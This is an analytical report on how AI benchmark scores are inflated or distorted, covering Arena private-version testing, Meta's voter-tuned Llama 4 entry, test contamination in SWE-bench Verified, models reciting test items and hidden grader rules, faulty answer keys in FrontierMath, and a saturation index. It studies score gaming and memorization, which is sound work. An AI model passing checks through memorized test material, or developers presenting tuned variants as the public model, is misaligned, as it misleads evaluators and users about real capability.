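Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of Arena data to see how much the data could help. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

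| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which Singh and colleagues see as a sign of overfitting. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge and multiple-choice technique, so a slightly lower score there doesn't mean the better conversational answers were worthless. A separate set of conversations with different users would have been a better test for overfitting.

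LMArena, the company that runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which on the usual Elo scale means winning 51.6% of the time against an otherwise equal opponent, and says the advantage fades as new votes come in. It also points out that any developer could test private versions under a policy published in March 2024, and that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge, while the site uses people.

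The 17-point difference between the identical copies is within the margin of error, as LMArena says, but choosing the best of many noisy results inflates a score because the results vary by chance. LMArena's objection to the paper's simulation is more convincing. The simulated benefit depends on how much the researchers assumed versions vary, and the paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in LMArena's rankings.

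LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. New votes can remove the part of the developer's advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing or training a model to suit LMArena's voters.

In April 2025, Meta publicized a high Arena score for "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different version of Llama 4 from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. The public version later ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder reports that Yann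 LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

### Practice environments

Reinforcement learning has made it possible to train on much more complicated test-like tasks. This training uses environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can attempt a job and a program can check the result. *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, says an environment usually includes realistic files and messages, working copies of programs such as Salesforce and Microsoft 365, and tasks with automatic checks. The same tasks and checks can be used for training or testing. Such an environment looks a lot like OSWorld, and a collection of software bugs with automated tests looks like SWE-bench.

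Developers spend heavily on these environments. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, describe them as central to how leading companies train models. They cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Scale AI, which sells training data, says that nearly half of its new data projects for model training involve them. Neither figure measures how closely the environments resemble any benchmark.

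Some developers check their training tasks for direct overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that work through a command line. The developers compared every task with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This check can find copied or paraphrased questions, but it doesn't measure how much a model gains from practicing the same general kind of work, which is the purpose of the training.

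A developer could measure that gain by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation and leaving benchmark-like environments out of one copy's training. Outsiders can't do this for the leading models, so they can't say how much of the recent rise in scores on Terminal-Bench or OSWorld comes from practice on similar tasks.

### When the practice is worth having

Practice on test-like tasks can teach a model useful skills. A company that sells a coding assistant should train it to repair software, and its SWE-bench score should then rise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up. Similarly, the researchers would rather give every model the same preparation than try to police how developers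 train their models.

Training on a benchmark's kind of task is more useful the more closely the benchmark resembles the work people want done. Few users need a model to be good at choosing between lettered options, so most of the MMLU gain from that skill has little value to them. Many users do need software repaired, but a model might still learn habits that suit the benchmark's projects and tests and help less with other code.

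*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, shows one way to test for this. Each of its 24 groups has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same simulated business. Each training task involves some of the business's rules, and the test tasks combine those rules in new ways. If a training task demonstrated the whole test procedure, a higher score might only mean the model had reused a template. If the two sets had nothing in common, a flat score would not show that the model had failed to learn, because the training would have contained nothing useful for the test.

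By the same reasoning, a commercial model trained on copies of office programs should also do better at jobs that require the same skills in a program it has never practiced on. The ARC Challenge experiment suggests an easier check, which is to keep the questions and change the format. If most of a new model's lead disappears when the format changes, the model has mainly learned the format.

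## Leaked questions and answers, and what freshly written tests show

With contamination, a model may have already seen some of the test questions, whereas a model that has only practiced on similar tasks still faces new ones. Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the model scores as well on them.

### How test material gets into training data

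Developers train models on huge collections of web pages and public code. These can include anything people post about a benchmark, such as copies of the test, papers that print sample questions, and forum threads about the answers.

A test made from public software can leak even if nobody copies the test. SWE-bench gives a model old code containing a bug that programmers have since fixed, and tests whether the model can fix it. Training data usually contains a recent copy of each project, which includes the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2, a public collection of code from 2023, for the fixes used in six bug-repair benchmarks and found about 70% of them.

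Benchmark makers can put a distinctive marker, or canary string, in their files so that developers can find those files and remove them from training data. This doesn't help when someone reposts an answer without the marker. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledges that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, probably got into the model's training data despite the company's precautions. The model scored 86.9% with search tools and 24.0% without tools or extended reasoning, partly by working answers out. Among its short responses, which left little room for reasoning, 15.1% were correct, and Anthropic considers this a better upper bound on memorization.

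Partial exposure can help a model even if it can't recite the answer. On a four-option question, a vague memory that two options are wrong doubles the chance of a correct guess. On a software task, it helps to know which file the programmers changed or what they named a new function. But exposure doesn't guarantee success. Wu and colleagues examined 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the ten best entries all failed, although the models had probably seen the fixes. On 16 of those tasks, the models looked for the fault in the wrong place.

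A rough formula explains why the same leak helps some models much more than others:

points gained = e × r × (1 − p)

- e is the share of questions that leaked.
- r is the chance that exposure rescues a question the model would otherwise miss.
- p is the score the model would get without the leak.

If 80% of the questions leaked, and exposure lets a model correctly answer half of the leaked questions it would otherwise have missed, a model that would have scored 30% gains 28 points, while one that would have scored 90% gains only 4. This calculation assumes that easy and hard questions leak equally often.

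### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model doesn't see the tests that grade its repair. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct repair, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The repair has to pass all of them.

Some of the original tasks were unfair or impossible, so OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each. It published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

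In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected repairs that worked. One set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned.
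- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI examined, and comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that o3, a strong model, often failed. Faulty tasks were bound to be overrepresented among them, so the rate can't be applied to the other 362. Some of those may also have faults, but not ones that stopped o3.

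Faulty tests make it more useful for a model to have seen related material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. A good programmer working only from the description could write a sound repair and still fail. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added "edit_only" around version 4.1. The model needed to remember only the project's release notes, not the repair itself.

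OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task when given a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a file, a function and a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix from the task's ID. Each model had evidently been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each could recall.

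The audit also did not measure how many points of any score came from exposure. OpenAI still concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. The audit does give good reason to distrust small differences between leading models. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to pass fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and about 12 points of Claude Mythos 5's 95.5% would be suspect. The 12-point estimate may be too high, because a model can sometimes guess what a badly specified test requires.

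Some tasks include the answer in their own text, so a model can find it there without having seen it in training. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues found in 2024 that the problem description or its comments contained the solution for 32.67% of the successful repairs they checked.

### How many points exposure adds

Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect. For each model, they identified the SWE-bench Verified fixes that were still present in the project's code when the model's training data ended. They treated those tasks as exposed and recalculated the model's score without them. GPT-4's score fell by 42.5% of its original value and GPT-5's by 10.3%.

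These drops overstate the effect because the unexposed tasks are harder. Tasks that take an experienced programmer one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the unexposed set for Claude 4. The last column below corrects for this, using the results by difficulty that Wu and colleagues also published. It gives the score each model would get on the full benchmark if, at each difficulty level, it did as well as it did on the unexposed tasks.

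| Best entry using | All 500 tasks | Unexposed tasks | Unexposed, original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 62.8% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| o3 | 68.2% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Claude 4 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 73.9% |

On this estimate, exposure added about 11 points to GPT-4o's score and 3 or 4 to the scores of Claude 4 and GPT-5. The rise from GPT-4 to Claude 4 is 54 points on the full benchmark and 59 without the exposed tasks. The rise is larger without them because the older models apparently depended more on exposure.

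Each corrected score is based on fewer than 180 tasks and could be several points off by chance. The method also misses leaks through release notes and online discussions, so some of the tasks counted as unexposed had probably leaked. Wu and colleagues emphasize that scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks fell by more than 20%, but Claude 4 attempted only 25 unexposed tasks of that length, so its drop amounts to two or three tasks.

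Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, kept the tasks but disguised the code. They renamed files, functions and classes (Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite"), reordered parts of files, rewrote some code without changing its behavior, and rephrased the problem descriptions. The tests still had to give the same results after these changes.

| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
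|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the most signs of leakage) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6 to 7 points each, while rephrasing the description lowered them by at most 2. The models also took many more steps, mostly to navigate the code. On one Django task, the model took 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same repair.

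Disguised names could lower scores by making any project harder to understand. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that programmers had created after its release. It scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder in itself. The result is not conclusive, because the model would have lost only four or five tasks if the disguise had reduced its score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified.

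The 6 to 14 points include the models' general familiarity with Django as well as whatever they remembered about these particular repairs. A programmer who has used Django for years would also be slower in a disguised copy, and a model's knowledge of popular software is useful to people who use it.

### Repeating an old test with new questions

Before language models became prominent, computer-vision researchers worried that years of competition on the same test images had produced models that worked well only on those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. They took pictures from the original sources and followed the original selection instructions.

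Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues divided such a drop into three parts:

drop = adaptation to the old test + difference in difficulty + chance

Chance could explain only about one point of the drop in accuracy on the 10,000 new ImageNet pictures. Later models generally lost slightly less than earlier ones, and the ranking barely changed. If adaptation to the test had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, because researchers had been tuning models to the test for longer by then. AlexNet, an influential early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The gap between them was 26 points on the old pictures and 28 on the new ones.

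Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. As evidence, they showed that when they instead chose the pictures from the same pool that human annotators most often agreed on, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test, rather than 12 points lower. A lower score on a remade test is therefore weak evidence of leakage unless someone has checked that the new questions are equally hard.

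Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K's school mathematics problems in number of steps and size of answer. Other people tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

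The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models did worse on them, as did Yi, Gemma and CodeLlama models to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models had little or no drop. Even the models whose scores fell could do the mathematics. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

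Leaked questions are only one possible reason for these drops. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that the new problems might differ from GSM8K's in some way nobody controlled for, or that models might have learned GSM8K's style of question. Zhang and colleagues did find that models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's questions, as they would if they had been trained on it. But one of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability, and Llemma, whose makers had found a few GSM8K questions in its training data, had almost no drop. Training on similar problems, or choosing among versions of a model by their GSM8K scores, probably explains part of the drops.

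Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. It seems unlikely that the company filtered the training data carefully for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think a sufficiently strong model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them, which the formula above would predict.

### New competitions and refreshed tests

Competitions provide new questions every year. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after the training data for Claude Mythos Preview ended, so its questions could not have leaked into that data. In Anthropic's tests, the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3% on the Olympiad and Mythos Preview scored 97.6%. Between the same two models, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 80.8% to 93.9%. The Olympiad gain was about four times as large in points, although the higher starting score on SWE-bench Verified left much less room for improvement.

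The Olympiad has only six problems, and two of the three models that graded the proofs were Anthropic's. The third, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions. MathArena, an independent project that tests models on recent competitions, had given Opus 4.6 a similar score of 47.0%. A model can't have memorized the answers to new problems, but it may still benefit from training on decades of earlier Olympiads.

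Developers can also rewrite existing questions. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, in its training data. The company changed 100 of the questions or their images while trying to keep the difficulty the same. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did slightly better on the changed versions. Finding a test in the training data therefore doesn't prove that the leak raised the score. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, out of its results because it couldn't easily write equivalent questions.

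Other benchmarks add new tasks regularly. SWE-rebench collects recent software faults so that testers can use only those from after a model's release. Chen and colleagues took their 110 new tasks from it. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17% on these, compared with 47% on SWE-bench Verified. Leakage may not explain the whole 30-point gap, because the new tasks may be harder and disguising the old ones had lowered the same model's score by only 11 points.

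Test makers can also write tasks from scratch and keep most of them secret. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) does this with 76 of its 100 software tasks, and its makers checked the tasks for overlap with 93 public datasets. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of leakage in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified and recommended it as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

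### Models that recite the test

Some recent models show much stronger signs of leakage than the leading ones in these comparisons. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models on 20 benchmarks. It gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let the model keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, and in one case reproduced a spelling mistake.

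The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer, without having been shown any of it. ERNIE did this for 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did it for 9% of HumanEval and less than 1% of GSM8K. Reproducing a question this way is very strong evidence that the model had seen it before, because a model could not guess a whole question and its answer word for word.

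The researchers then marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the average scores:

| Base model | Reported average | With leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2% | 68.6% |

ERNIE drops from first to last when every question it had memorized is counted as wrong, and its GSM8K score falls from 91% to 17%. That penalty is far too harsh. The published figures imply that ERNIE answered about 92% of the leaked questions correctly and 86% of the others, so the leak may have added only about 5 points. The true effect could be larger, because the model may also have memorized questions that it didn't recite.

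There are also signs that the hidden tests used to grade long tasks have leaked. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This is weak evidence by itself, since music textbooks contain similar ranges. But the model stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they changed the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as guessing.

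Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 83.8% on 89 software tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE and 68.0% on modified versions of them. The modified tasks may be harder, so this 16-point drop is best treated as a rough upper estimate of how much familiarity with the tasks raised the original score. Even a much smaller advantage could determine which of several similar models ranks first. For the leading developers' models, estimates of this advantage on SWE-bench Verified range from about 3 to 14 points. That could account for much of a 10-point lead, but not for the 54-point rise from GPT-4 to Claude 4.

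## Faulty questions, score ceilings and saturation

Leaked answers raise scores, whereas wrong answer keys and faulty graders usually lower them.

### How errors set a ceiling

A question's wording may allow two readings, its answer key may be wrong, or its grader may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. One formula covers all of these faults:

expected score = (1 − w) × p + w × q

- w is the share of questions with a fault.
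- p is the solver's accuracy on the sound questions.
- q is the chance that the grader accepts the solver's answer to a faulty question.

A perfect solver answers every sound question correctly, so p is 100% and the score ceiling is 1 − w(1 − q), where w is the share of questions that are faulty and q is the share of those on which the solver's answer is marked correct. If 50 questions on a 500-question test have wrong answer keys, w is 10%. A perfect solver never gives the wrong answers in the key, so q is zero and the ceiling is 90%.

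Gains just below a ceiling are larger than they look. Suppose a model's score rises from 81% to 87% on a test where faulty questions cap scores at 90%. Its accuracy on the sound questions has risen from 90% to 96.7%, which eliminates two thirds of its mistakes on them. If the maximum were assumed to be 100%, the same gain would seem to eliminate only about a third of its mistakes.

Correcting faulty questions helps strong models most. Suppose 10% of a test's questions are faulty and models get no credit on them. If the corrected questions are as hard as the rest, a model with 80% accuracy on sound questions rises from 72% to 80%, while one with 10% accuracy rises only from 9% to 10%. Faults therefore push the best models' scores closer together. Corrections can also lower scores if the old grader accepted wrong answers.

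A score above the ceiling suggests that a model knows or can guess what a faulty grader will accept, as with the top scores on SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI's audit. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, which would put that benchmark's ceiling near 70% if no model could pass the broken tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) listed Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%. Despite its moderate score, Opus 4.7 may already have been solving about nine in ten of the sound tasks, though the true figure is probably lower because models can pass some broken tasks.

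Removing doubtful questions raises the ceiling but leaves a smaller test. HLE-Diamond, the refined version of HLE that Artificial Analysis now uses, has 1,000 questions, compared with 2,500 in the public HLE set. For a model that scores 65%, the smaller set increases the standard error from about 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points.

### Finding the wrong answers

Experts can't easily recheck thousands of questions, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for suspicious patterns in models' results. They started from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average contains all of a test's information about ability, the results must follow the logistic curve with the same slope for every question. Better models should then do better on each question, and models that get one question right should tend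 to get the others right too.

A question may have a wrong answer key if models' results on it don't fit their results on the rest of the test. To find such questions, the researchers used two measures of how well the results on each question agree with those on the other questions, and a third of how well they agree with the models' total scores. A language model then reviewed the suspicious questions and gave brief reasons, and human experts made the final decision.

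Truong and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, where human annotators had already marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. It found those questions faster than two simpler methods, though none of the signals found them all. Errors in a test can also change how models rank when most strong models score near the maximum. According to the paper, correcting GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place among the models compared.

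Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed up to 84% of the flagged questions as faulty. This percentage applies only to questions the method had flagged as suspicious, not to whole benchmarks. The *AI Index Report 2026* confuses the two when it cites the work for "error rates" of up to 42%. The underlying chart shows the share confirmed among 50 flagged questions, so 42% means 21 faulty questions. On a test of 1,000 questions, that would establish an error rate of only 2.1%, plus any errors among the 950 unflagged questions.

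The method can wrongly flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill, because it assumes that the whole benchmark measures one ability. It also can't detect a wrong answer key when every model's answer is marked wrong, because there is then no variation between models to compare. This is a serious limitation on very hard benchmarks, where all models often fail many of the same questions.

### The FrontierMath correction

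FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, had far more errors than expected. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. At release, Epoch AI estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong answer or a faulty checking program. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

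A few errors were found one at a time. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one Tier 4 problem, and it retroactively credited five GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 entries with solving it. It also found a mistake in the wording of a public example problem. Several models had correctly solved the problem as written but had been marked wrong because their answers didn't match the answer key.

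Epoch AI used AI to review all the FrontierMath problems. According to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and staff believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June, with errors addressed in 42% of the original problems.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. Together these are 147 of 350 problems, or 42% of the whole benchmark, whereas the *AI Index* figure is not a share of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that every model's score rose while the rankings stayed similar.

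GPT-5.5's reported Tier 4 score doubled, from the 35.4% OpenAI listed in April to 72.5% on the corrected set. The second figure appears in *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, which took it from LM Council, a website that collects benchmark results. The article attributes most of the rise to the corrections.

Counting problems is one way to check that explanation. The private part of Tier 4 shrank from 48 problems to 41, and Epoch AI corrected at most 12 of those 41. If nothing else changed, a system could therefore solve at most 12 more problems than before. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages.

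| System | Solved before correction | Solved after correction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 48 (35.4%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 of 48 (39.6%) | 32 of 41 (78.0%) | 13 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | 31 of 41 (75.6%) | 8 |

GPT-5.5's percentage fits 40 problems better than 41, so one problem probably went unscored. The corrections could explain its increase only if it had failed all 12 corrected problems before and solved them all afterward. Its score on 41 problems would then have been 71%, so the corrections can account for at most about 35 of the 37 points.

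A less extreme assumption is that GPT-5.5 solved the same share of the corrected problems as of the sound ones. About 29 of the 48 original problems were sound, and its 17 solutions amount to 59% of those. Its new score would therefore be about 59%, a rise of 23 points. The other 14 points of the increase would come from chance or from differences in how the testers ran the model. Chance could easily explain much of that, because the standard error on so few problems is about 7 points.

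At least one of the 13 extra solutions GPT-5.5 Pro gained must have a cause other than the corrections. The published prompt, the tools and the limit of 1 million tokens per problem are the same in both versions. But OpenAI produced the April scores in a research environment at very high reasoning effort, while the June scores come through LM Council. The AI co-mathematician's settings definitely differed, because its first result came without the computing limits applied to other systems.

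Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's April figures are comparable to Epoch AI's. OpenAI's table and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* both give the earlier GPT-5.4 Pro 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. The Epoch AI report also notes that all the models Epoch AI had tested by then had together solved only 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.5 alone solved 29 on the corrected set. Such a large, sudden improvement in an unchanged model would be very hard to explain if the problems had not been corrected.

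In Tiers 1 to 3, errors in the problems had made the test look about half solved when it was nearly solved. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems. If all 128 had been impossible to answer correctly, the highest possible score would have been 57%, and GPT-5.5 Pro's April score of 52.4% would have meant that it solved 91% of the sound problems. If only a third of the 300 had fatal faults, as the May review suggested, that share would have been about 79%. After the correction, LM Council listed the model at 87.7%.

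The correction also changes how to read GPT-5's results from October 2025, when its score seemed to level off below 50% however many attempts it had. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10% of problems and concluded that another 20% were probably out of reach for all the models of the time. But more than 40% of problems had errors, so many that seemed out of reach may have had a wrong recorded answer. The ten unsolved problems that GPT-5 attempted another 100 times probably included several with wrong recorded answers.

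Using AI to review a test can bias its scores upward. Reviewers tend to look hardest at problems where strong models disagree with the answer key, so they are less likely to notice a wrong answer in the key that the models also give, or a grader that is too lenient. A review that worked only from disagreements would remove the errors that lower scores and leave those that raise them.

### A measure of saturation

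Even a test with no errors can become saturated. Ott and colleagues described saturation across AI benchmarks in 2022 but gave no numerical rule for deciding when a benchmark is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposed such a rule.

Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the test seems to allow. If the scores are close together but well below that level, the benchmark is instead said to be in stagnation, which better models might later end. The definition doesn't mention human performance, and models can all beat people on a test while still differing measurably from one another.

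The index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ m]

S = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models' scores divided by its standard error. S is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call benchmarks with an S of 0.7 or more highly saturated, and those with 0.9 or more very highly saturated.

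Normally, m would be the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. If the best and fifth-best models scored 90% and 86% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, m would be about 14, which gives a standard error of 12.2 points, an R of 0.33 and an S of 0.90. Setting m to 198 would give a standard error of 3.3 points, an R of 1.23 and an S of 0.22.

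The table compares this example with two benchmarks from OpenAI's April 2026 table.

| Benchmark | Best and fifth-best scores | S with square root | S with all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, 198 questions | 90.0%, 86.0% | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| GPQA Diamond, 198 questions | 94.4%, 92.8% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 before correction, 290 questions | 52.4%, 43.8% | 0.78 | 0.01 |

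The same scores can therefore make a benchmark look saturated or unsaturated, depending on how many questions the index counts. Treating 198 questions as 14 exaggerates the role of chance. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of their benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

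A low S doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can separate the top models, either. A difference is significant at the conventional 95% level only if R is at least 1.96, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02. In the worked example, the full calculation gives an S of 0.22, which counts as low saturation, yet the 4-point gap could still be due to chance. The formula also treats the two models' results as independent. When models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, comparing them question by question can detect smaller differences.

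The old version of FrontierMath has an S of 0.78, which counts as high saturation, although the best score was 52.4%. The formula for S uses only the gap between models' scores, so it can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one that they all find too hard, or from one whose errors keep every score low.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They classified 29 as highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated. Saturation was lower in larger tests and higher in older ones, and these were the most consistent patterns when the researchers considered many benchmark features together.

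Part of the effect of test size comes from the formula. If the worked example had 100 times as many questions and the same two scores, R would be about three times as large and S would fall from 0.90 to 0.34. Larger tests can measure smaller differences, but this result doesn't show that models take longer to master larger tests.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more often saturated is modest. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this trend taken alone was not statistically significant. The figure for newer benchmarks may be more striking, since more than two in five already had trouble separating the top models.

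The researchers found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, and advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the saturation rate from 50% to 25%, we would expect one of the four private benchmarks to be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily hide that difference. The advice is still sensible, because developers can train models on similar tasks even when the questions are secret.

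Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49. Tests written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example. ARC-AGI-1 is probably saturated now. In OpenAI's April table, five models score between 93.5% and 98.0% on it, which gives an S of about 0.78 if the test had 100 puzzles, as it did for o3-preview.

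Saturation can be good news. If a test is sound and covers a whole skill, models that score near the top may have mastered that skill. A spelling test that every student passes has served its purpose, but the teacher needs another test to find out who writes best.

### Saturated safety tests

Saturation is a bigger problem when a company uses a test to decide whether a model is dangerous. If a model scores low on a test of computer attacks after serious efforts at elicitation, that is evidence it can't carry out harder attacks. Once a model solves nearly everything, the test no longer provides that reassurance, and assessors have to look for other evidence. The high score doesn't prove the model is dangerous, because real attacks may require skills the test leaves out.

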